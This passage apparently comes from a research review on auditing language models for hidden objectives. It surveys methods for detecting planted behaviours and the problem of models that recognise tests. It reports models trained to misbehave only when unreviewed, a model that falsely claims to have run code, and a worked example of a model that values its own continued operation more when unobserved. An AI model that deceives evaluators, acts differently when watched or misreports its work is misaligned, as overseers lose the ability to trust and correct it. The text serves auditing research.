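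In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a small, randomly chosen share of a model's weights on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour. A model that already had the behaviour, or a related one, learned it faster than a model that did not. The method distinguished seven AuditBench models from the Qwen3 14B model on which they were built, most clearly when 10% to 20% of the weights could change. However, Kane and colleagues had selected models whose behaviours were easy to see, and did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit. The auditor also needs to guess which behaviour to look for.

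The best results from examining model internals come from Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*. They learned a set of features shared by four language models, then searched a fifth for activity that these features couldn't reproduce. They planted odd objectives, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand, in both Mistral and Qwen. The planted objective ranked first among the unexplained features in all six runs. Intervening on the model eliminated the behaviour, while matched controls stayed at zero. Two established methods failed to find the objectives in Mistral.

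### Objectives that nobody planted

These success rates may not carry over to objectives that arise in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training changes a small and interpretable part of a model's representations, which could make a planted behaviour easier to find than one that emerged diffusely. Their agent also started with the information that there was something to find. It could make nine wrong guesses without penalty, whereas someone auditing an ordinarily trained model wouldn't know which of her ten suspicions was right.

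Wu and Che's method looks for ways in which one model differs from others. A passion for an invented dessert stands out, but a value that all the models had acquired from similar training data would not. If the utilities of capable models converge, as Mazeika and colleagues report, this method could be least able to flag their most important values.

Most of the planted behaviours are also not objectives in the sense used here. Flattering users or becoming increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation continues could be a habit that involves no ranking of outcomes. An auditor who correctly names such a behaviour has found a disposition, but would still need interventions to find out what produces it.

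Ordinary, unplanted objectives may be easier to audit, because a model may never have been trained to deny them. The AuditBench models with the strongest training of that kind were among the hardest to audit. Kane and colleagues also tested behaviours that nobody had planted. Qwen 3.6 35B sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. Training just 5% of the adjustable weights brought this behaviour to 64% of the level that full training produced. The figure was 0% for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, which an earlier search had not found in the model. This is encouraging, but falsely claiming to have run code is again a behaviour rather than an objective, and the earlier search had already found it.

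### Models that recognise the test

A model may also choose differently when it recognises that someone is testing it. Suppose it recognises a test in a share r of runs and then picks customers' welfare over its own continued operation with probability a. In the other runs, it does so with probability v. The auditor observes

P = r × a + (1 − r) × v

If r is 95%, a is 98% and v is 40%, she observes 95.1%. In ordinary use, where the model might suspect a test in only 10% of runs, the rate would be 45.8%. Repeating the questionnaire would not reveal this difference. Even if she knew that r was 95%, an observed rate of 95.1% would be compatible with any v from 2% to 100%. If the model always recognised the test, the data would contain no information about v.

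Kane and colleagues built a simple version of this problem. They trained models to misbehave only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the responses. One model stopped warning users about obvious dangers. Ten prompting attacks, with 100 responses to each, failed to distinguish five such models from controls that always behaved well. Training 5% of the weights on examples of the bad behaviour did distinguish them, because the models with the hidden behaviour learned to show it everywhere faster than the controls did. Without controls, comparing the five suspected behaviours within each model identified the right one in four of five cases. However, these models respond to an explicit statement about review, which is much cruder than inferring from a question's style that it belongs to a test.

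An auditor can reduce the problem by making her tests resemble ordinary work and comparing them with records of real use. If she has access to activations, she can also look for a representation of being tested and steer against it. Hua and colleagues (2025) tried this on a model they had trained to act differently in evaluations, and the steering made it act as it would in deployment. If steering changed an ordinary model's choices, she would still need the controls described above to show that it had altered the model's recognition of the test and not its preferences.

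### Matching the evidence to the claim

An auditor can use the table below to check that a claim goes no further than its evidence. A claim in a later row can hold even when one in an earlier row doesn't. For instance, a direction can control a model's choices even if the utilities used to find it change with the wording of the prompt.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
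| A utility function fits the choices under this protocol | Accurate predictions for pairs left out of the fitting, including close ones; predicted percentages that match the observed ones; few cycles | A lookup table, a simple heuristic, or knowledge of what people value |
| The utility function is stable across protocols | The same ranking with different orders, wording, menus and answer formats, with and without reasoning; similar gaps, if the claim depends on them | A consistently imitated character, or a model that recognises every version as a test |
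| It predicts other behaviour | A prediction made in advance about a task that doesn't ask for preferences, with controls to show that the task is sensitive enough | Separate habits that happen to agree with the ranking, or a charity's general reputation |
| The model uses it internally to choose | Steering that shifts uninstructed choices as predicted, when random directions do not; weaker preferences after removing the representation and any substitutes; the same effects in new tasks | A broader representation, such as general approval or willingness to comply, or an objective that applies only in the situations tested |
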